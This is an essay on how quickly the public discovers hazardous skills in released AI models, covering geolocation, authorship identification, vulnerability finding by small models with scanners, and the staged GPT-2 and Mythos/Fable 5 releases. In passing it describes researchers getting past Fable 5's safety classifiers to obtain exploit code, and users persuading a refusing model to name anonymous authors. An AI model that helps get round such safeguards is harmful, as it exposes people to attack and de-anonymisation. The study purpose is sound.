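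These two cases became well known because people noticed them quickly, so even with exact dates they would be weak evidence of how long discovery usually takes or how often users miss a skill altogether.

### Why the public noticed so quickly

The cases are more useful as evidence of what makes discovery fast. Once people started to look, both skills scored highly on every factor in the earlier formula for the expected lag.

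The tests were easy to run. Anyone with a subscription and a phone could photograph a street and ask o3 about it, and Piper needed only 125 words from a draft she already had. Neither test required a laboratory, a scaffold or special knowledge. If Manual do Usuário is right about the origin of the craze, OpenAI's announcement had also shown people what to try, so they did not have to discover the skill by accident.

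Users could also check the answer immediately, because people know where they took their own holiday pictures and what they have written. Hardly any user could have checked GPT-5's answers about virology experiments this way.

Curious users can easily check the model's answer because they already know where the photograph was taken or who wrote the text. A stalker trying to locate a photograph, or an employer trying to unmask an anonymous critic, would have to rely on a model that is sometimes confidently wrong. When Piper tried another friend's writing, Claude named a third friend, and someone acting on that answer would have accused the wrong person. A stalker can go to the suggested place and look, but a wrong name may be harder to detect. How easily the public discovered these skills is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could misuse them.

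The results were also easy to share. A photograph and a correct guess fit in a single post, and users didn't have to admit to doing anything wrong. Readers needed no technical background to enjoy the guesses as a game or be alarmed by them.

In the second case, regular private tests also helped. Piper had given the same film review to Opus 4.6 the week before, so she could see at once that something had changed. Without that comparison, she might have assumed Claude had long had the skill, or not noticed it at all. Most people who tried o3 had no earlier results to compare it with, so the press described an ability that was at least 11 months old as new.

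Bellingcat seems not to have had such a routine, although its staff locate photographs professionally and few people were better placed to recognise the skill. They tested chatbots in 2023 and found them inadequate. GPT-4V reached the public that September. In April 2025 Higgins was still comparing the latest models with the group's 2023 results, which suggests that Bellingcat had not repeated its test. It retested within months of o3's release. It left out five photographs that it had published since the earlier test, because models might have seen them along with the answers. Tests avoid this problem only while they stay private, so Piper can no longer rely on several of hers, whose texts she has now published.

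A routine test works only if the model attempts it. When users repeated the authorship test on the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, it refused much more often. One person whom Opus 4.7 had identified never got the right name from Opus 4.8, even when it guessed. Another user succeeded with one text. With a second text, that user needed four rounds of persuasion to get any guesses, and the right name was not among the first twenty. Opus 4.7 named the author of the second text without refusing.

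Users disagree about why Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor at identifying anonymous writers. Anthropic may have trained it not to identify people, which would protect some writers from people who are merely curious. It may also have become less capable in several respects, since it did worse on some unrelated tests too. Some users think the model still has the skill, because models learn it by predicting large amounts of text by known authors, and later training to refuse would not erase it.

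If Opus 4.7 had behaved the same way, Piper's test would probably have produced a refusal or a wrong name, and she would have had nothing to report. Refusals can thus lengthen the discovery lag while they reduce misuse. They would delay people like Piper, who try a test only once or twice on each new model, more than someone with a strong reason to keep trying.

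## Skills that went unnoticed in models already released

Users learned within days that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken and that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify the author of a text, because anyone could try these skills and check the answers. Other skills have gone unnoticed for months in released models. Showing this requires demonstrating the skill in an older model and finding out when people first reported it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for finding security flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. The earliest case involves GPT-3.

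### Working step by step

GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when it had to give the answer straight away, but did much better when the request led it to write out its working first. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, after a January 2022 paper from Google. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) tested the method on three large models with arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. With only eight worked examples in the request, Google's PaLM model set a record on a collection of mathematical word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a separate checker for its answers.

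A later experiment, cited in *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*, showed that even the examples were unnecessary. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each request raised the share of problems that an off-the-shelf model of GPT-3's size solved from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic test, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder one.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern suggests that writing out the steps of a problem helps a model by making each step easier. If a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, it solves the whole problem with probability *P*^*n*, so a modest gain per step becomes a large gain overall. With five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%. Gwern suspects that models seldom write out steps unprompted because people seldom show their working in the text that models learn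 from.

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the Google paper, and concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. But people had noticed the effect long before Google published its measurements. According to Gwern, early GPT-3 users, including players of AI Dungeon, discovered it in July 2020, about a month after the private beta opened. They wrote a fictional conversation in which a character solved a sum one step at a time. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and the research collective EleutherAI and then several academic groups rediscovered it. Bowman, whose estimate was "several months", cites academic work from 2021 onwards.

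One early report suggests why the news spread slowly. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a forum post, describes using AI Dungeon to get the model to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between separate conversations. The writer reports almost giving up several times, and a reader who tried something similar got a muddled answer. Professional researchers could easily overlook a result that hobbyists had obtained in a fantasy game and that took patience to reproduce. According to a comment under the post, The Atlantic covered it in April 2026.

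Chain-of-thought prompting improved performance on many kinds of task, so anyone who tested GPT-3 for a hazardous skill in 2020 without it could have greatly underestimated that skill. Gwern's general rule is that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

A very large number of users does not guarantee quick discovery either. In November 2023, a year after its launch, ChatGPT could be made to emit parts of its training data, which its users had not publicly reported, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

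### Small models and an old flaw

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The announcement featured flaws that Mythos had found in two free operating systems. One had been in FreeBSD for 17 years and let an attacker take complete control of any machine that used a common system for sharing files over a network. The other, a much subtler flaw, had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

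Within two days, the security company AISLE had shown the same code to much weaker models. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE extracted the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told eight models that some of the function's input came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight detected the flaw. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

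That smallest model was GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 together with the larger GPT-OSS-120b. Neither could have learned about the flaw in training, because nobody had reported it when they were trained. They must therefore have been able to recognise flaws of this kind from the day they came out, about eight months before AISLE's test. The same is true of two older models in the test: Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, and DeepSeek R1, which came out that January, about 15 months before the test. These figures are upper limits on how long the skill went unnoticed in each model, since somebody may have demonstrated it earlier with a different flaw.

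The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the eight models, even though AISLE included a hint about the kind of arithmetic that goes wrong. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the flaw fully, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, came close. The other six missed essential parts, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, described the code as robust.

AISLE also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible outlines, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to get past the main practical obstacle, and AISLE did not test their alternatives. Fort accepts that Mythos may be ahead at exploitation. If so, older models had an unnoticed ability to recognise flaws, but not necessarily to turn them into working attacks.

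Fort concludes that the value in this field lies in the system around the model, not in the model. This conclusion suits AISLE, whose business is such a system, one that can run on any company's models. But outsiders have confirmed more than 180 flaws it found in over 30 software projects since mid-2025, and it published the models' full answers so that others could check them.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

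Showing a model the faulty function removes most of the work of finding the flaw. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, and anyone doing a real search starts without knowing which of them contains a flaw, or whether any does.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published ten days after the Mythos announcement, makes this objection and tests it. Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, used three leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that it classed as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). It ran each model eight times on each of the two flaws, giving it the whole file that contained the flaw and asking it to find the vulnerability. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 runs. In another 18, they mentioned the right function but put a different bug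 first.

The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. The three commercial models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs, although none worked out its full extent. With the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave one complete explanation and seven partial ones, while Gemini missed the flaw all eight times. Semgrep writes in its summary that none of the models find the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That is too strong for the FreeBSD flaw, unless the choice of function counts as such a hint. Semgrep's article and tables also give different results for DeepSeek R1 on that function. The whole-file results still support Semgrep's main point, that AISLE's first test showed that models could recognise the flaws but not that they could discover them.

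The other part of the objection concerns false alarms. A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. This led Fort to add an update two days after the announcement. AISLE repeated the test with more models, three times each. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, just as they had in the faulty code. When a model reports a flaw in both versions, its report doesn't show whether the flaw is there.

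In a large search, false alarms matter more than missed flaws. Suppose that 10 of the kernel's 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a model detects two-thirds of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other files. It will report about seven real flaws and 350 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports will be right. Detecting all 10 flaws would bring that share to just under 3%, while detecting two-thirds with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would bring it to 16%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who simply asks a cheap model to look for flaws may conclude that it can't find them.

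In 2025, the best automated systems were already reporting software flaws with an accuracy of over 90%, but the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave little sign of this. Lbath and colleagues note that curl's maintainers could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received that year, and that the lead maintainer found most of those written with AI invalid. Careless users had sent so many bad reports that they obscured what careful users could do with similar models.

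### Searching a whole operating system

AISLE answered the objection about a week later by releasing a scanner that goes through an entire codebase. Fort describes the scanner, a single program of about 1,700 lines, in *System Over Model*. For each file, it has a model write background notes, look for flaws, and then review each suspected flaw several times. During these reviews, the model can search the rest of the code. The scanner shows the model every file, so the model never decides where to look next. By default it uses GPT-5.4 nano, which was then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model.

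AISLE first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Three open-weight models were in both this test and the earlier one with the isolated function, so their results can be compared. The table gives the number of correct results in three runs.

| Model | Faulty function alone | Repaired function alone | Faulty file, with scanner | Repaired file, with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
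| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The models' task was harder with the scanner, and they missed the flaw in three of nine runs, up from none before. False alarms about this flaw fell from four in nine to one in nine. GPT-OSS-20b improved the most. Before, it could not reliably tell the two versions apart, and now it did so nearly every time. Three runs per model are too few for exact rates, and AISLE already knew which flaw it was looking for when it built the scanner.

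The search of the whole FreeBSD kernel is better evidence, because it found flaws that nobody had reported. The scanner read about 7.5 million lines of code in ten hours and produced hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them and began adding a fix. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when Fort wrote. AISLE spent less than $100 on computing for all these experiments, not counting the time its staff spent checking results.

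Fort acknowledges that the scanner could reliably detect only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort also does not claim that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw. AISLE had shown that cheap models could find simple flaws in a very large body of code, with help from experts at the end.

### Independent replications

*System Over Model, Tested*, by a researcher who writes as clearbluejar, repeats the experiment on a smaller scale. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner on the part of the FreeBSD kernel that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, using GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. At first both models seemed to fail. Gemma wrongly stated that the code contained a safety check and dismissed the flaw. GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly in one round of review but gave uncertain answers in the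 other two, so the scanner discarded the finding.

Repeating the tests gave different results. Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 further runs on the same file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 11 times in 14 has a 21% chance of missing the flaw on a single attempt but less than a 5% chance of missing it twice in a row. A tester who tries only once could easily record a skill as absent when the model shows it most of the time.

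Repeating the scan did not reduce the false alarms. When clearbluejar checked all 30 findings from Gemma's first run by hand, only one was a real defect, an unrelated bug that nobody had fixed. The researcher then added a step to the scanner that prompts the same model to assess whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and those of GPT-OSS-20b from 21 to four. In a separate check, the new step kept the genuine FreeBSD flaw in all five runs. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand. All the experiments together cost about $12.

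A publicly available model also found the OpenBSD flaw, which most of the small models had missed. In an August 2026 article on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security researcher Niels Provos explains that he added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998. He ran his own open-source scaffold on the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the program but could not prove it was real. Claude Opus 4.6, with some guidance from Provos, then confirmed it by crashing a test machine.

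Provos improved the scaffold and used it on modern software, where it found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used projects. One of the bugs was 18 years old, and the scaffold found it with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to Provos, the searches after the first one ran without steering, although he still had to help with some of the later work of confirming flaws and judging their severity. A search cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. A smaller open-weight model could not run the scaffold, so a better scaffold did not make up for every weakness in a model.

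Provos's rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw is weaker evidence than the discovery of new flaws, because he knew the flaw was there and knew the code better than almost anyone. AISLE's results on the famous FreeBSD flaw are also weaker evidence. But it is hard to attribute all the findings to hindsight, because two groups using different scaffolds found new flaws with cheap or open-weight models, and clearbluejar's run turned up an unfixed bug by accident.

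### Dating the skill

These experiments show what models could do from April 2026 onward, but not when AI systems first became able to find flaws on their own. Lbath and colleagues tried to establish this in their November 2026 survey. They used AI agents to collect and read more than 50,000 sources, then built a timeline of 128 dated steps in four tasks: finding flaws, confirming that they are real, writing fixes, and checking the fixes. Direct evidence from real software supports 85 of these steps. The other 43 are based on benchmarks or inference, and the survey reports them separately.

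The survey rates how much of a task a system does without people, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the system contributes nothing, and at level 1 it only gives advice. The table shows when a system first reached each higher level in finding flaws in real software. The record begins in January 2024.

| Level | What the system can do | First documented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies | January 2024 |
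| 3 | Plan and run the whole task, with a person to set up each target or help when it gets stuck | October 2024 |
| 4 | Complete the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
| 5 | Choose its own targets and work on them over long periods | July 2026 |

The survey counts a level only if most of the system's results are correct, and it calls such a system capable. It calls a system expert if its results are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has measured experts. A higher category requires expert accuracy on code that specialists and automated tools had already examined for years. The survey bases these ratings on the share of reported flaws that are real, because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed.

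By this measure, unattended discovery began in mid-2025 with an agent from the company XBOW, about ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Organisations that pay for reports of flaws judged 72% of the agent's 886 closed reports to be genuine. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so this was arguably not fully unattended. Excluding that agent moves the date only to August 2025, when a system for testing Android apps reached expert accuracy by confirming 97% of the flaws it reported. Mythos was the first to reach the highest category, in May 2026, after independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 of its findings.

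The scores depend partly on judgement. At first, the levels the researchers assigned matched the software's in only 10 of 16 cases. After the researchers made their scoring rules more precise and had the software score everything again, the levels matched for 90% of the individual steps.

### How long the skill took to spread

Lbath and colleagues also measured how long it took for a system that anyone could sign up for, and for an open-weight system, to match the first system of any kind. The table covers level 4 work done on real software without human help.

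| Task and accuracy | First system | First public system | Delay in months | First open-weight system | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, capable | June 2025 | November 2025 | 5.0 | April 2026 | 9.9 |
| Finding flaws, expert | August 2025 | May 2026 | 8.9 | October 2026 | 13.7 |
| Confirming flaws, capable | June 2025 | September 2025 | 2.3 | April 2026 | 9.9 |
| Confirming flaws, expert | August 2025 | May 2026 | 8.9 | October 2026 | 13.7 |
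| Writing fixes, capable | October 2025 | October 2025 | 0.2 | Not yet shown | – |
| Checking fixes, capable | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6.4 | Not yet shown | – |

Some of these figures rest on very few sources. The nine-month delay for public systems at expert accuracy starts from the August 2025 study of Android apps. That delay could be anywhere from a few days to almost ten months, depending on which of the earliest sources one leaves out.

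These intervals run from one system to another, so they are not discovery lags. They are also upper bounds on the time the skill took to spread, as Lbath and colleagues stress. The survey can date only the first documented use on real software, and a model may have had the skill long before that.

A simple equation relates the two kinds of delay. Let *c* be the time between the first model with the skill and the first open-weight model with it. Let *L*₁ be the time it took people to document the skill in the first model, and *L*₂ the time it took them in the open-weight model. The delay in the table is then

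*D* = *c* + *L*₂ − *L*₁.

The survey estimates *c* separately, using twelve security benchmarks on which open-weight models reached the scores of closed models about eight months later. For finding flaws, *D* is about 10 months at capable accuracy and 14 at expert accuracy. Subtracting *c* shows that people took roughly two to six months longer to document the skill in open-weight models than in the first models. If people documented the skill in the first models immediately, the discovery lag for open-weight models is also two to six months. If a laboratory had delayed sharing its results, the lag would be longer by the length of that delay.

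This estimate is rough. The uncertainty in the benchmark figure alone, 5.4 to 10 months, means the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about eight months, and benchmark scores may not rise at the same rate as success on real software. Under the equation, *D* is an upper bound on *c* only if *L*₂ is at least as large as *L*₁. That seems likely for finding flaws, because companies that sell security tools have good reason to announce an advance, but it might not hold for a skill that a developer preferred not to announce.

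Scaffolds complicate the dates further. Lbath and colleagues rate access to the whole system, so a system that runs a private scaffold on a public model counts as private, even though the public lacks only the scaffold. Some of the delay in the table is therefore probably time the public spent waiting for usable software after models with the skill had been released.

### What held discovery up

For a few models, the lag can be calculated directly from the release date. The table shows the first documented use of each skill by anyone.

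| Model and skill | Release | First documented | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, solving problems step by step | June 2020, private beta | July 2020, by users | About a month |
| DeepSeek R1, recognising a simple flaw in a short piece of code | January 2025 | April 2026, by AISLE | 15 months at most |
| GPT-OSS-20b, the same skill | August 2025 | April 2026, by AISLE | Eight months at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview, finding and exploiting flaws | April 2026, to partners | April 2026, by Anthropic | None |
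| GLM 5.3, exploiting flaws in web browsers | August 2026 | September 2026, by Anthropic | About a month |

The lags were short when someone had planned to test for the skill. By the time Z.AI released GLM 5.3, Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation were ready to test its hacking ability. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic found the model produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, and that the government centre placed it about four months behind the American frontier. As far as the evidence goes, nobody had overlooked this skill for long in older open-weight models. Those models were probably worse at hacking, so the months between Mythos and GLM 5.3 mostly reflect progress rather than slow discovery.

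Someone could have run a test like AISLE's first one, using a different flaw, as soon as DeepSeek R1 came out. There was no technical obstacle, since the test used no scaffold, cost almost nothing and took at most two days. The delay of up to 15 months in discovering this narrow skill came from nobody publicly testing for it. Anthropic's announcement gave people a reason to test for it and a famous example to use.

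Finding flaws in a whole codebase required a scaffold. Without one, the models in Semgrep's tests nearly always missed the flaw, and the small models in AISLE's tests could seldom tell faulty code from repaired code. But the scaffold that AISLE released was short and simple, and the company had it working about a week after its first article. The lack of a scaffold can explain why millions of ordinary users did not discover the skill, but it explains only a small part of a delay of many months unless the scaffold is hard to write.

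Most people would have found the scanner hard to write. AISLE had been running such systems since mid-2025 and built its knowledge of common flaws into the scanner's instructions. Experts also had to pick out the real flaws from dozens of plausible ones. The need for expertise may be weakening. Lbath and colleagues found that public records credited 10,326 different people or organisations with finding flaws between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Those with no previous credit received 70% of the credits, compared with 51% in 2025. Few of the records list the tools the finders used, so AI may not be the whole reason for these changes.

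XBOW, AISLE and several academic groups were looking for such skills in 2025 and published what they found. People outside the security field mostly paid attention only when Anthropic declined to release a model. Similarly, GPT-3's early users described step-by-step prompting in public long before researchers took it up. In both cases, much of the delay came after the first discovery, when few people knew about it. More users or better scaffolds would have done little to shorten that part of the delay.

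It is still uncertain how far back the skill goes. The oldest model to detect the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's tests was DeepSeek R1, but it also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Qwen3 32B, released three months later, usually told the two versions apart, and older models that AISLE did not test on this flaw might have done so too. None of these studies ran a 2026 scanner on open-weight models from 2023 or 2024, using flaws that became known only after those models were released. Those models can still be downloaded, and the test would be cheap at the prices clearbluejar paid.

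## What staged releases have revealed

A company that releases a model in stages knows who could use it at each stage and from what date, while outsiders who test an old model have to reconstruct this afterwards. Each stage is therefore a kind of natural experiment, in which a known group uses the model for a known time before the company decides what to do next. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's releases of its Mythos models in 2026 are both well documented publicly. In both cases, the people with early access mostly examined dangers that the company had already named.

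### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it worried that people would misuse the model's fluent text, for example to spread disinformation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI began to release larger versions step by step in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the process, explains that the intervals between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The table includes scores from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each version's text.

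| Release | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Four research groups studied the largest version of GPT-2 before its release. Researchers at Cornell looked at how easily its text could mislead people, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon group tested it for bias. The group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on a specialised subject.

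In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had helped select GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. By November, the survey scores were making it less cautious, because the largest version scored only 0.19 points higher than the one already public. The Middlebury researchers had meanwhile shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

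Nine months into the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the model on their own computers.

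All of this may have had little effect on the final step. In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan. The Middlebury result might have done so, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. Withholding it would have achieved less by then, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Its policy director, Jack Clark, had told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and would have to create their own.

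Releasing small versions first can fail to reveal a skill that is reliable only in the largest version, as GPT-3's arithmetic was. Nine months of public use of the smaller GPT-2 models might have revealed little about such a skill. The partners did have the largest version, but they were studying particular questions about persuasion, extremism, bias and detection, not programming. According to OpenAI's timeline, in July 2019, five months after the first release, an outside developer produced a tool based on GPT-2 that completed programmers' code.

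### Fifty partners and a known skill

In April 2026, Anthropic staged a release by user instead of by size, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to a programme called Project Glasswing. The model's announcement prompted AISLE's tests of cheaper models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud business. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they could start discovering its hazardous skills before the public heard of it.

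Anthropic discovered the model's most dangerous skill before the partners got access, when it used Mythos Preview to find thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the partners access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers got hold of an equally capable model.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in other ways, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

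The more surprising result was how slowly people could fix the flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 severe ones to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. This influenced the next stage. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also said Anthropic would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them.

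The public learned about these discoveries later than the partners did. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is available. Anthropic therefore published totals and a few examples, and described disclosed flaws as a lagging indicator of what AI models can do. Longer secrecy was reasonable here, but with a limited release, the first sighting can come well before public discovery.

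### From partners to the public

It is harder to say why Anthropic moved to a general release. In April, it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it wanted to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 22 May, it said no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this kind. On 2 June, it said it had still not developed them. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

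Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, which may account for much of the progress. The company attributed the release to better safeguards and did not mention anything the partners had learned about the model. Its head of product told Fortune (2026) that the company had wanted to make the model generally available safely as soon as it could, even though some harmless requests might be blocked at first.

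Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners on the same day, 9 June, but the two have different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. The older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

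Before the launch, outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past the safeguards. None had found a universal bypass, which would open up a wide range of harmful uses. The UK government's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at the time that it was probably impossible to rule out such bypasses completely.

### The suspension of Fable 5

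Public use led to a change within two days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune on 11 June that Anthropic was changing its approach after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. The criticism concerned the product's behaviour rather than a hazardous skill.

The next day, 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

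Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the Trump administration imposed the controls after Amazon's report alarmed it. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the government's concern.

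Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could identify them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any of the skills that set Mythos apart.

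Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and there is also a technical reason for some caution. In its first statement, Anthropic described the flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed as minor and previously known. A model can sometimes recall a known flaw from its training data, and, as with the FreeBSD flaw, reproducing a result is easier than finding it first. The same caution applies to Fable 5's own result, because if the flaws were already known, finding them was not good evidence of exceptional skill in any of these models.

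The government treated the episode as a problem to fix. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying, when the controls ended, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. In these statements, neither official addressed Anthropic's finding that older models could do the same things.

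Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, criticised the choice of export controls. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), she says the controls stopped allied governments from using the model just when they were supposed to be using it for cyber defence. The US government had few other tools, and an executive order signed earlier that month gave it no mechanism to stop a release.

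On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

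In response to the episode, Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to any future model that significantly advances skills relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release.

### What the three days measured

Other intervals in the Fable 5 episode are at least as relevant to how quickly the public discovers dangers as the time from the model's release to the government's order. That interval is short and exact, so it is easy to cite as evidence that discovery takes only days.

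| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | Government order, 12 June | 3 days |
| Government order, 12 June | Return of Fable 5, 1 July | 19 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview's hacking skill, 7 April | Release of Fable 5, 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 already in use, 7 April | Government order, 12 June | More than 9 weeks |

In those three days, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, their report reached the government, and the government acted. If the researchers started at the release, the bypass itself took at most three days. They were also not typical users, because Amazon's cloud business had been a Glasswing partner from the start.

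None of this measures how long the public took to discover a skill. If the relevant skill is the one Fable 5 displayed in Amazon's report, the delay has to be measured from the release of an older model. Opus 4.6, one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, was in use before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the delay was at least nine weeks unless somebody documented the same skill earlier, which may well have happened. If the relevant skill is the much stronger hacking ability of the Mythos class, the lag is negative, because the public had known about that ability for nine weeks before it could use Fable 5.

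Anthropic's proposed scale rates bypasses on four separate measures: how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find or obtain it. A bypass that only unlocks what weaker public models already do would score low on the first measure, however quickly someone found it.

### Skills outside security

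Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, for about two months before a version reached the public. This was a thorough trial of the model's security skills but probably a poor trial of its other skills, because the partners had access in order to protect software. Nearly everything in Anthropic's account of the first weeks concerns software flaws. The main exception is also a security task: a partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

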